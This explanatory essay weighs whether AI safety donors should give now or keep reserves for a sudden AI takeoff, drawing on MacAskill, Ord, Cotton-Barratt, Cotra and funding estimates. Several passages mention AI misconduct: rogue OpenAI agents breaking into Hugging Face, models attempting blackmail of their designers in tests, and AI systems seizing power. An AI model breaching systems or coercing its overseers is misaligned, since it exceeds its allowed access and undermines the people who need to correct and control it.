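# Spending now versus holding reserves for a sudden AI takeoff

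## The choice a funder faces

A donor has $1 billion, wants advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to go well, and must decide how much of the money to give away this year. Giving $50 million would match the 5 per cent of assets that a private foundation in the United States must pay out each year. Giving $500 million would make the donor the second-largest funder of AI safety in the world, if other funders keep to their current plans. Giving nothing is legal if the money is in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account with no payout rule. Whatever the donor keeps can grow in the stock market. It may be more useful in a few years, when AI systems could be improving so fast that researchers or governments need large sums at once, or it may come too late to change anything.

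Every funder in this field has to divide its money between grants today, investment, and a reserve held for a period of very rapid AI progress. The division matters more in 2026 than it used to, because the owners of AI companies are now rich enough to give tens of billions of dollars, and donors' advisers disagree sharply about when to give it.

### AGI and takeoff

Most of the disagreement concerns the years around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. An AGI could do the whole job of a research director at a safety nonprofit, including choosing experiments and defending the budget. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly that level to far beyond human ability. A laboratory whose AI systems match its own scientists at the start of a takeoff might, by the end, have systems that can do a year of the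 entire staff's work in an afternoon. A takeoff is sudden if it lasts between a few days and about a year, and gradual if it lasts several years or more.

AI systems that speed up AI research could drive a takeoff, with each generation helping to build the next one faster. This is usually called an intelligence explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that it could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. In an interview the same year with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, MacAskill took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. If that timeline is right, the donor is planning for events that may begin before 2030.

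### Three uses for the money

MacAskill returned to the donor's problem in July 2026, in a conversation with Tom Davidson, his colleague at the research organisation Forethought. He described three options: making ordinary grants, which the donor would have made anyway; investing to give more in the coming years; and spending now on whatever will let the donor give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. The last option can be called "preparatory spending".

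Ordinary grants pay for work that is useful in itself. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, awarded $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The argument for making many such grants quickly is that some opportunities close. *We need unhobbled donors*, an appeal for faster giving, argues that candidates and the Trump administration are settling their positions on AI in 2026, and that those positions will shape what people run on in 2028. A donor who waits two years will have missed the chance to influence them.

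Investing appeals to donors who expect AI to make shareholders in AI companies very rich. Forethought's episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* puts plausible returns at 10 to 100 times the original stake. At the bottom of that range, a donor with $1 billion who gave away $100 million this year and invested the rest would later have $9 billion. MacAskill also thinks most philanthropic money would do more good during the intelligence explosion than before it, contrary to the common assumption that it must all be spent by the time AGI arrives. One reason is that funders could then buy AI labour (research and other work done by AI systems, sold as model access or computing time) instead of waiting for organisations to hire people.

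GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, offers an example of preparatory spending from outside AI. It pays recipients by mobile phone, but many do not own one. This year it secured investment to build a supply chain for phones, so that it can grow quickly if money from AI fortunes arrives (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). A funder of AI safety might similarly train grantmakers or negotiate access to computing time well before needing either.

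MacAskill suspects that preparatory spending will often turn out to be the best of the three options. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from the grantmaking platform Manifund, Carol N (2026) partly agrees but doubts that anyone can separate such spending from ordinary grants. Ordinary grants start organisations, which need calendar time to work out what to do and to earn outsiders' trust. The grants also give funders practice and produce results they can learn from.

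Redwood Research is a good example for her side. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI called in two outside groups to analyse the breach, and one was Redwood, which had received an ordinary grant eight months earlier. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that a donor who cuts ordinary grants to build a reserve may also reduce the number of organisations able to use it. The two camps are far apart on the total. MacAskill's draft figure is about 5 per cent of a large donor's budget by the end of 2029, while Manifund's is 30 to 50 per cent.

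### Present spending and available capital

AI safety nonprofits spend somewhat more than $1 billion a year, and the sum is growing fast. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of eleven funders, total roughly $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026, counting some money twice when one funder passes it to another. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total, but that entry may be too high. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, about half of the $2 billion that Coefficient will give away this year goes to global health charities, which leaves about $1 billion for all its other causes, including AI safety and farm animal welfare.

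The capital that could go to AI safety is many times larger. Informal estimates from 2026 put it at $40 billion to $100 billion, most of it in shares of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A rough tally of the shareholders supports the upper end. If about 7 per cent of the company ends up funding AI safety, that is about $105 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its stock-market listing in November 2026. A few days after the listing, Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued Anthropic's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts at about $144 billion, but that total covers every cause and moves with the share price. The seven founders' separate promise of $112 billion is not legally binding. Nobody has the money for AI safety in hand yet. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and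 the founders may have to wait until November for much of theirs.

Even when the shares can be sold, the proceeds may exceed the field's absorptive capacity, which is the amount of money it can use well in a given period. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, counts only strictly defined safety work and sketches a scenario in which donors offer $6.84 billion a year from 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion that first year. Every step of the scenario is a guess, from share prices to donors' preferences, but the gap is wide enough that some of it would remain even after fairly large errors.

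If the donor gave away the full $1 billion this year, it would nearly double what safety nonprofits spend. The same sum is only 1 to 2.5 per cent of the capital that may become available later. That difference is by itself a reason to give early, unless the donor's investments grow faster than everyone else's.

The counterargument concerns the quality of the grants still open. Marginal value is the good that the next dollar does, as opposed to the average dollar. If the first $100 million in a year pays for ten excellent research teams and the next $100 million pays for ten passable ones, the average is still good, but the marginal value is that of the passable teams. Diminishing returns are the fall in marginal value as more money is spent in the same period. One informal estimate from 2026 is that the grants now open to AI safety funders are several times worse than the average grant already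 made, and that doubling the field's yearly spending would roughly halve the value of the next dollar again. A donor with $10,000 can ignore diminishing returns because a gift of that size is too small to affect marginal value. This is probably one reason Forethought finds the case for waiting much weaker for small donors.

### Why suddenness pulls both ways

A reserve is useful only if there is time to spend it. The warning period runs from when a funder recognises that a takeoff is near or under way to when safety work no longer helps. Suppose a laboratory's AI systems start running its research unaided in March, and by November they have become too capable for outside safety work to affect them. A funder who recognises this change in March has eight months to spend the reserve, but one who doesn't recognise it until August has only three.

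As an invented example, suppose the donor holds back $500 million, can place $20 million a month well once the warning comes, and gets three months. Only $60 million goes out in time, and the other $440 million does no good. But suppose a dollar in those months does ten times as much as a dollar today, because researchers can finally study the systems that matter. Then the $60 million is worth $600 million of today's grants, slightly more than giving away all $500 million now (leaving diminishing returns aside). It would be better still to give $440 million now and keep $60 million, for a total worth $1,040 million. If a dollar in the warning period does only five times as much, holding back the full $500 million is worth just $300 million, far less than giving it all away now, but keeping $60 million is still better than keeping nothing.

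So a short warning period limits how much a reserve can usefully hold, but it can also make those few months the most valuable time to spend. The $20 million a month is the least certain number in the example. It is plausible for grants to organisations that must recruit people, but may be far too low for a funder who can buy AI labour by the hour.

A gradual takeoff relaxes the limit because the donor has years to spend the money. But governments and other donors also have years to notice and fund the obvious things themselves, which makes the donor's contribution less valuable.

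An earlier model of when to spend on AI safety, which Tristan Cook helped build, allows for both effects. It includes a "fire alarm", after which funders can spend their remaining capital and safety research can bring higher returns than before. Cook still guesses that funders should give more aggressively before the alarm, because he thinks capital will most likely be useless once AI has far surpassed people.

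### Giving now or later, and what a near takeoff changes

Donors in every field face a milder form of this choice. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (Trammell, 2018) treats it as a comparison of two rates. For a donor who expects to learn nothing new about where to give, waiting is better if investments grow faster than the cost of doing a given amount of good. If investments return *r* a year and that cost rises by *c* a year, waiting *T* years multiplies the good done by ((1 + *r*) / (1 + *c*))^*T*.

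Patient philanthropy applies the formula over decades or even centuries, investing money so that the returns compound. At 5 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes about $17 million in two hundred years. Philip Trammell, an economist, made the case at length to Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' ...*, adding that later donors will know more and that the most pivotal moment for giving probably lies in the future. But waiting carries serious risks. *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* lists three ways in which saved money can become worthless: a catastrophe that ends civilisation, expropriation, and value drift, in which the people who control a fund gradually abandon its purpose. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that poor people who receive cash today could put it in the same index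 fund and earn the same return. This objection applies to cash transfers but has less force for AI safety, where donors fund research and policy work and the question is when that work should be done.

A takeoff within a few years undermines the patient argument, because returns have little time to compound. Take *r* as 7 per cent and *c* as 3 per cent, again for illustration. Waiting a century multiplies the good done by about 45, while waiting five years multiplies it by about 1.2. A modest chance of losing the money, or of spending it too late, is enough to cancel the five-year gain. Anyone who recommends waiting for a takeoff must therefore rely not on ordinary market returns but on AI investments that grow many times over, or on a period in which each dollar does far more than it does now.

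Trammell's own reasoning may even favour spending once such a period begins. When asked about COVID-19, he advised patient donors not to spend on it, arguing that governments would pay for a crisis whose damage was mostly short-term. He suggested they wait for a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects, and a takeoff would fit that description very well.

The political theorist Rob Reich argued in *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 discussion in Asterisk, that if AGI brings abundance within ten or twenty years, fewer causes will need charity by then, which strengthens the case for spending now.

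### The questions in order

The donor can take the decision in steps, since each answer informs the next. The first step is to estimate how much good another million dollars does today, and how quickly that falls as more money goes out. The donor can then estimate what the same million could buy during a takeoff, when AI labour may be plentiful but time is short, and whether money will still be able to change anything afterwards. The decision also depends on how fast the donor's investments will grow in the meantime and how much other donors will give. From these estimates the donor can work out a spending rate, the share of capital to give away each year. The next step is to decide how large a reserve to keep, which signals should release it, and how to pay out hundreds of millions of dollars within days or weeks without wasting them. Finally, the donor can consider how far to trust the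 evidence, given that no funder has ever been through a takeoff.

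## What money buys now

To estimate what another million dollars would do for AI safety today, a funder has to compare the next few years with and without the grant. An organisation's record shows what its average dollar did, but the funder needs to know which project the extra money would fund, whether someone else would otherwise pay for it, and whether it would finish before a takeoff.

### Estimating the value of one more grant

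A hypothetical training programme spends $50,000 on each of its 100 trainees, and 30 per cent of them go on to do useful safety research. A grant of $1 million would pay for 20 more people. If they did as well as the first 100, six would become useful researchers, at about $167,000 each. But the programme has already taken its strongest applicants, so perhaps only three of the 20 would succeed, and one of those three would have entered the field anyway. The grant would then add two researchers at $500,000 each, and the marginal dollar would buy a third as many researchers as the average one. If the funder also sees a one-in-four chance that a takeoff will be over before those two can contribute, the expected cost of each rises to about $667,000.

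People who run such programmes dispute the size of the drop. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a defender of one programme wrote that its scholars had repeatedly done better or worse than staff expected, even after staff had reviewed their research plans. An extra place can also let the programme support a mentor it otherwise couldn't, who selects people by different criteria. A critic answered that a programme with half the money would surely keep its better applicants, so its average would go up. The disagreement is about how well anyone can predict who will do good research. If selection were guesswork, the extra 20 people would do as well as the first 100.

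In global health, the charity evaluator GiveWell publishes estimates of what it costs to save a life. AI safety has nothing comparable. *GiveWell for AI Safety* tried to evaluate marginal donations in a field of more than 50 organisations, but it was based on about 20 hours of work and says it would probably be quite different after 100. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, does use cost-effectiveness estimates, according to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a 2025 post by one of its staff. So a large donor mostly has to rely on advisers' estimates or make its own.

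### The quality of the grants still open

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety analyst, informally estimates that the next grants are several times worse than the average grant already made. The threefold drop in the training example is similar. His estimate is one person's judgement, but anyone would expect some drop because of diminishing returns.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) is more encouraging. It says that Coefficient's advisers can typically offer outside donors grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. This is partly because it matters who funds policy work. Conservative groups benefit from recognisably conservative donors, and groups working on European policy from European ones. Many organisations also want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their budget,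 so a dollar from someone else may allow them to accept roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient also admits to blind spots that other funders could correct.

The article invites anyone who gives at least $250,000 a year to get in touch, so Coefficient has an interest in telling prospective donors that good opportunities remain. Still, the claim is compatible with Stein-Perlman's. If Good Ventures' marginal grant does a quarter as much good as its average grant, then an opportunity four times better than the marginal grant is only as good as the average one. The figures are from October 2025, and the spending listed in the AI safety funders' bulletin has roughly tripled since then. Coefficient doesn't say how much money it could place at those multiples, which matters far more to a donor with $1 billion than to one with $1 million.

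In 2026 Coefficient committed $1 billion to GiveWell, its largest recent grant in global health, deliberately funding well past the best opportunities. *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* reports that Coefficient described the grant as a one-off surge, meant to build capacity before a much larger wave of giving. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* quotes Coefficient's concession that the marginal cost-effectiveness of money directed by GiveWell would be lower than in the past couple of years. If returns fall in a field with measurable outcomes and an experienced evaluator, they probably fall faster in AI safety, where a funder may not learn for years whether a grant worked.

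Fast spending can also change who applies. Forethought lists the risk that overspending will attract grifters or distort the field as a consideration against its own case for waiting. Paying out a large reserve in a hurry would carry at least as much of this risk as a generous budget today. As in other booms, once people learn that funders will pay for almost anything labelled "AI safety", more of them put that label on their proposals, and grantmakers have less time to judge each application. A funder who doubles the budget without hiring more reviewers should therefore expect the worst new grants to be worse than the applications it used to reject.

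### Ord's five considerations

A good grant can also come at the wrong time. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked when different kinds of work do the most to prevent human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. He identified one general reason to work later and four reasons to do certain things sooner.

The reason to wait is that more distant dangers are harder to understand, so researchers are more likely to spend years on the wrong problem or on one that others would have solved anyway. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a 2023 statement reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* that people had once expected advanced AI to emerge from agents competing with one another and evolving in ways nobody could observe. Almost no one had predicted how capable language models trained on human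 text would become. Someone who spent 2014 designing safeguards for competing agents would have done better to wait and study language models.

Work that sets a field's direction is more useful when done early, because the sooner the field changes direction, the less effort it wastes. Suppose a $200,000 review finds that a training programme is turning out too many people in one crowded speciality and too few who can secure a laboratory's computers. A review finished in 2026 could redirect three or four yearly intakes before 2030, while one finished in 2029 could redirect only one.

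Self-improvement is also more valuable when done early. Ord uses the term for lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, better management, or a lower risk that an organisation collapses. A safety nonprofit that builds a secure facility for testing dangerous models can use it in every later project, so it gets more from the facility by building it at the start.

Growth, which means using resources now to have more later, is another reason to start early. Ord thought that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. In AI safety, BlueDot Impact's online courses have trained more than 4,500 people, and MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. But Ord warned that a movement that grows too fast can lose its values or become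 more likely to fall apart. When the Effective Altruism Forum featured his essay again in January 2026, the commenter Mjreard argued that the field still lacked the talent and power it needed, and that people and money had several times been drawn away from programmes that were growing well.

Serial depth refers to work that must happen in sequence. For example, a team might have to invent a way of detecting deception in a model, test it on several generations of models, and persuade an AI company to adopt it before a regulator could rely on it. Hiring four times as many people would not make this four times faster. Ord was least sure of this consideration, because the business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most, which he thought hardly justified starting decades ahead.

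Ord therefore concluded that the field should spend the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leave most research on specific risks for later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much then as later. He accepted that some early research would be worth doing because it gave the field credibility, attracted people or showed which risks were real.

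Ord's advice depended on AI timelines that have since shortened. He was working from a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave human-level AI an even chance by 2040, and the decade he was advising on ended in 2024. If a takeoff may begin before 2030, movement growth has a few years to produce results instead of a few decades. Nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing early which work will prove useful, is a weaker objection to direct research now that researchers can study systems that are probably similar to the dangerous ones. Starting early also leaves more time for research that must be done in sequence. A couple of extra years for this mattered little in 2014, but that is now about as long as a funder can count on having. These changes make direct research more attractive, relative to movement building, than it was when Ord wrote.

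### Preparing for an early takeoff

Nobody knows when a takeoff will come, which is another reason to act soon. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that if AI arrives late, many people will have had time to work on making it safe. If it arrives early, only the people already working on safety can help, so the same effort makes up a much larger share of the total.

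Cotton-Barratt, who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this into a simple model. He compared "soon", which meant human-level AI within 20 years, with "later", which meant 20 to 70 years away. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he reasoned, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. The value of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work that the problem will ever receive. If the later problem gets ten times as much work, an extra unit there does a tenth as much. The value of work on the soon problem (*S*) relative to work on the later one (*L*) is

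*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)]

where *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will be to it, and *r* is the total work it will receive. Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues for estimates. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. An extra unit of work aimed at early AI was therefore worth about three times as much as one aimed at later AI, even though early AI seemed far less likely.

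He also built a model in which work attracts more work, so that adding 1 per cent to the effort today leaves it 1 per cent larger from then on. This model instead made work on later AI worth about one and a half times as much as work on early AI. He expected the truth to lie in between. The colleagues' estimates also varied widely. In the first model, taking the lowest answer to every question makes work on early AI worth about an eighth as much as work on later AI, and taking the highest makes it worth about 150 times as much, so the model is more useful for showing what to estimate than for settling the question.

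His "soon" ran until 2035, which many people in the field now think is ample time for AGI to arrive. The same reasoning applies to the shorter periods that concern a donor in 2026. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a takeoff by the end of 2028, and that the field will have spent $5 billion by then, or $50 billion if the takeoff comes later. If today's work is equally relevant to both cases, the ratio is ⅓ × 1 × 10, or about 3.3 again, so money that helps with a takeoff by 2028 is worth about three times as much as money that helps only with a later one. This assumes that other donors' money really will arrive in those later years.

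### Lead times

What a funder can still buy for a 2028 takeoff depends on how long each purchase takes to become useful. The lead times below are rough guesses, but they differ from one another by much more than the likely errors.

| What the money pays for | Lead time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Another experiment by an existing team | Weeks | Running it and checking the result |
| A new test or dataset | Months to a year | Building it and getting others to use it |
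| A newly trained researcher | One to five years | Anything from a short mentored programme to a doctorate |
| A new organisation | Two to three years | Hiring, finding a useful agenda, building a reputation |
| Policymakers' trust | Several years | Giving sound advice repeatedly, often before anyone asks for it |
| Physical stockpiles and pilot factories | Several years | Trials, permits and construction |

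Organisations that Coefficient has funded give some sense of how quickly new groups develop. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, started in 2022, and by 2025 the International AI Safety Report was citing its work. Timaeus, which studies how abilities develop inside a model during training, began in August 2023 as a project planned to last six months. In June 2026 it announced a merger into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. It took almost three years to get from a small first grant to a group that could use that much money.

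In a sudden takeoff, a funder has less than three years to act. If the warning period lasts *W* months and a project has a lead time of *L* months, a grant made at the warning buys *W* − *L* months of useful work, or nothing if *L* is longer than *W*. With a nine-month warning period, an experiment that takes one month to set up leaves eight months to use the results, while an organisation that needs 24 months to become useful won't be ready in time. A grant made *t* months before the warning buys *W* + *t* − *L* months. If the donor funds the same organisation today, it will have three useful months if the warning comes in 18 months, and 21 if the warning comes in three years.

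Physical preparations may have the longest lead times. In a comment on Carol N's reply to MacAskill, David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, gave the examples of growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He wants this work done long before AGI because he expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise sharply as AGI gets close.

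AI labour may eventually do some of the research that now needs trained staff, but earning a legislator's trust or getting through a growing season will be harder to speed up. Forethought reports that MacAskill himself worries the whole case for waiting might fail if expanding philanthropy well depends on learning from the real world step by step, which no amount of AI labour can speed up.

Cotton-Barratt's argument is in some tension with the argument from lead times. He gives extra weight to an early takeoff, but a doctoral student who starts in 2027 will be no help with a takeoff in 2028. The donor's best long-lead grants are for a takeoff in the early 2030s, while the best grants for 2028 go to people who are already trained. A donor who takes both dates seriously has to make both kinds of grant now. Only experiments that take a few weeks can safely wait for the warning, and only if somebody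 has already trained the team that will run them.

### Which early grants pay off later

Supporters of early giving also claim that grants made now create opportunities for later money. According to the 2026 appeal for faster giving that urged donors to influence the 2028 candidates, new billionaire funders will at first have to choose among existing organisations, so whoever starts one now partly decides where the billions will go. Carol N adds that funders rarely move quickly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones, and can name only one classic example, the novelist and philanthropist MacKenzie Scott.

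In the first section's example, a donor could place only $20 million a month after the warning. Suppose that spending $50 million now on new organisations raises that limit to $30 million a month. Over a three-month warning period, the donor can then place an extra $30 million. If a dollar in those months does ten times as much good as a dollar today, the extra money does as much good as $300 million of today's grants, or $150 million if the multiple is five. Both figures are well above the $80 million spent in total, but the whole gain depends on the new organisations being ready in time and having room for the money.

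Manifund has tried to measure such a return from a real grant. According to its 2026 post *When you donate can matter more than where*, its grantmakers gave Timaeus its first $143,000 in 2023, and the group raised about $600,000 in total that year. The post credits Timaeus with a fifth of the $160 million that Resolution later received, or $32 million, and calculates a 53-fold return on the $600,000. At that rate, the original grant would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund's whole regranting programme has cost to date.

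The calculation has several weaknesses. Manifund is assessing its own grant, and it chose which grant to assess after seeing how well the recipient had done. The one-fifth figure is a guess. The return measures how much money a later funder was willing to put in, which may not track the safety research produced. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, gave Timaeus $455,000 a few months later, so Manifund's money may have mattered mainly by letting the group start sooner. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, said the group started months earlier because of Manifund's grant.

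The same sum is more informative if we assume that every other grant in the programme achieved nothing. The $7.6 million return on $5.2 million is then a gain of 46 per cent, or about 13 per cent a year if Manifund had spent all the money three years ago. That would be a good result for a share portfolio but well short of the tenfold gains Forethought hopes to see from AI investments. The other grants presumably did achieve something, so the true figure could be much higher. But the $7.6 million came from one success among many grants, as is normal in early-stage investing, so a donor who makes only a few early grants may well get nothing.

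Early grants also differ from investments because the donor never gets the money back. An early shareholder in a successful company can sell shares to fund a reserve, but an early donor to Timaeus has nothing to sell. Manifund (2025) complained in a conference talk that funders set grants by what a project costs and ignore what it is worth, so spotting a good project early doesn't leave anyone with more to give. One reader of its post on Timaeus proposed that a large funder who later backs an organisation should repay the small funder who backed it first. Until such arrangements are common, a donor can treat an early grant as an investment for the field but has to subtract it from its own reserve.

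Strictly speaking, grants compound when they pay for something that produces more of itself. Training researchers comes closest, since some of them become mentors. If new researchers take two years to become mentors and each generation is 1.5 times as large as the one before, the original spending will have produced 1.5 times as much capacity after two years and about 3.4 times as much after six. A takeoff in 2029 would leave time for one round. Most early grants are better described as paying for one-off improvements that last, such as a new organisation or a test that many people use. For example, Coefficient supported researchers at Stanford who built Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that has become a standard way to check new models for dangerous cyber abilities before release.

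Other grants leave little that lasts. Computing time for an experiment on a model that its maker will retire next year produces little more than a result, though this may still be an excellent purchase if the result changes how the company releases the model. Political spending can be either kind. Carol N put the total cost of the 2026 US elections at $20 billion and named elections as the obvious place for large sums. Money spent on a losing candidate is mostly gone once the vote is over. A senator elected in November 2026 will be in office until January 2033, and many forecasts put the takeoff within that term. For any proposed grant, a donor can ask what will still exist in 2029 if it goes well, and who would be using it.

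### Waiting to learn

The most direct argument for holding reserves is that safety work will be worth much more when the danger is close. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe. A commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quoted this figure as the best case for OpenAI's approach. Christiano was discussing whether extra time late in AI development could make up for time lost earlier. By his arithmetic, losing a year now to gain half a year later breaks even if the later time is twice as valuable. He did not discuss how to divide a donor's budget. He also thought the average gap was smaller than tenfold, which implies that some early work was much better than most.

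The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) explained the reasoning in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. Safety researchers studying industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about modern AI, and researchers studying a chatbot may likewise learn little about systems that can invent weapons. But the alignment researchers Alexander asked said they already had enough work to do on existing models, and would rather understand those properly before the next generation came out. One said the argument for hurrying towards more advanced models had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

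Models have become much more useful to study since 2023. By October 2025, Coefficient Giving could cite models that had tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests. It also reported many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past, partly because better AI gives safety researchers better tools. Some of Christiano's tenfold gain has probably arrived already. If so, a donor who applies the full multiple to a future takeoff counts part of the gain twice.

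A donor may also want to wait because it doesn't yet know which approach works. Suppose it has $10 million and must choose between two approaches. One will do 10 units of good per million dollars and the other 2, but the donor can't tell which is which. Giving now produces 60 units on average. Waiting a year to find out would allow it to produce 100, so waiting is better unless the delay destroys more than 40 per cent of the money's value. A one-in-ten chance of a takeoff in that year would not be enough to change the answer, but a missed election or the loss of a key research team might be.

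But someone has to produce the information. If every funder waits for the others to try the two approaches, the donor will know no more in a year than it does now. Manifund calls a version of this "funder chicken", in which each funder holds on to its money in the hope that another will pay. The donor in the example can avoid this by splitting $2 million between the two approaches this year and spending the other $8 million on the better one next year. That produces 92 units if the delay doesn't reduce what the money achieves, and it works even if no other funder acts.

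Coefficient's own experience shows that waiting has a downside. It has acknowledged that it was slow to act on its view that more capable AI was raising the returns to technical safety research, and in 2025 it was still trying to catch up. It was glad that a smaller funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of that research in the meantime.

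## What money could buy while a takeoff is under way

A $100 million grant for safety research takes a long time to produce research. The organisations that receive it have to advertise posts, interview candidates and find managers, and the hundredth person they hire will probably be weaker than the tenth. The case for a large reserve depends on AI removing most of that delay. If an AI system could do the work of a good safety researcher, a funder could rent a thousand equally good copies and have them all working the same day.

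### From salaries to computing time

Once AI systems can do safety research, the amount done will depend on how many copies a funder can afford to run, so the field could put more money to good use. Returns would still diminish, since the copies would work on the most promising questions first, but they would probably diminish much more slowly than with human recruits.

The donor in the first section could spend only $20 million a month once the warning came, so it spent just $60 million of its $500 million reserve during a three-month warning period. If the donor can also spend $100 million a month on AI labour, the total rises to $360 million. Spending this quickly might reduce the good each dollar does from ten times that of a dollar today to three times. Even then, the $360 million would do as much good as $1,080 million in grants today, more than twice as much as giving away the full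 $500 million now.

Ajeya Cotra led technical AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, in 2024. In October 2025 she told 80,000 Hours that more than 80 per cent of the foundation's grant money paid for people to do research, policy analysis, advocacy and similar work. In a few years, she said, AI systems might do this work better than most of the human grantees. She said most of the money should then go to API credits, which pay for use of a company's model, or to renting GPUs, the chips that run the models. She agreed with her interviewer that the foundation's best plan might be to have billions of dollars ready for that moment.

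Cotra's list of uses for the money includes research on making AI systems honest and controllable. It also includes using AI systems to find and repair weaknesses in power grids and weapons systems before attackers exploit them with similar systems. They could help detect new diseases and design treatments, or help governments find agreements that both sides can accept.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use their own models for safety research, but Cotra thinks a philanthropist could still add to this work because the companies may do much less of it than they could. She thinks the most likely reason for their plan to fail is that competition will push them to keep using their AI labour to make AI more capable. A company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very good workers might put only 100 of them on safety. If a donor then paid for another 1,000, the number working on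 safety would be eleven times as large.

### MacAskill and Davidson's case

MacAskill and Davidson go further than Cotra and want most philanthropic money spent during the intelligence explosion. They expect the hiring problem to end and prices to change in the donor's favour. As Forethought describes the argument, relative prices shift when thinking becomes abundant. Legal analysis and software could become very cheap, while a vaccine factory would still need land, steel and permits. A donor who expects this should buy the factory early and leave much of the analysis until later.

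The two also expect "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts faster than large institutions. For example, a government health agency might take a year to change a budget written when drug design was expensive. Meanwhile, a donor could pay AI systems to work on diseases that no company finds profitable. The bargains would last only until the large institutions caught up, and other quick buyers would compete for them. Many of the new donors in this field made their money in AI companies, so they are unlikely to be slow.

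AI systems doing research would also work on whatever the buyer chose. Human researchers pick their subjects partly out of interest and partly for their careers, which leaves some important subjects short of people. MacAskill and Davidson suggest directing AI labour towards biodefence, information security and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). They also suggest neglected fields that need no laboratory, such as population ethics, which asks how to compare futures with different numbers of people.

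MacAskill's interest in such questions helps explain why he would wait. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), an episode from October, he and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed what it would take to reach the best futures, beyond preventing AI systems from seizing power. Carol N makes the same connection, saying MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so aiming for the best of them is worth more than preventing extinction. On that view, a donor loses less by waiting and may see more clearly what to pay for once the intelligence explosion has begun. A donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe has much less reason to accept his conclusion.

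The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the conclusion "bonkers". He argued that by the time the investments have paid off, either people will be dead or will have lost control, or things will be going well and funding will be plentiful (quoted by David Denkenberger under Carol N's reply). This is a serious objection to holding money until a takeoff is over, but a weaker one to a reserve that the donor spends in the first few months, while the outcome is still open.

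### Five per cent or 30 to 50 per cent

Under MacAskill's draft, a large donor would give about 5 per cent of its current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029, while Manifund recommends 30 to 50 per cent. If the capital that could go to AI safety is $40 billion to $100 billion, 5 per cent is $2 billion to $5 billion, or roughly $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion a year for three years, which is close to what safety nonprofits already spend. Manifund's range is between $4 billion and $17 billion a year, so the field would have to find good uses for roughly three to fifteen times its present spending. Carol N would put some of this money into elections, which can absorb far more than research organisations can.

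The percentages also depend heavily on the donor's wealth. According to Carol N, MacAskill puts the opportunities worth taking now at "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year". At $300 million a year, a donor would spend $900 million in three years, which is 5 per cent of an $18 billion fortune. The donor with $1 billion would use up nearly everything on the same opportunities. Even if MacAskill's reasoning is right, his 5 per cent is therefore a poor guide for all but the very largest donors.

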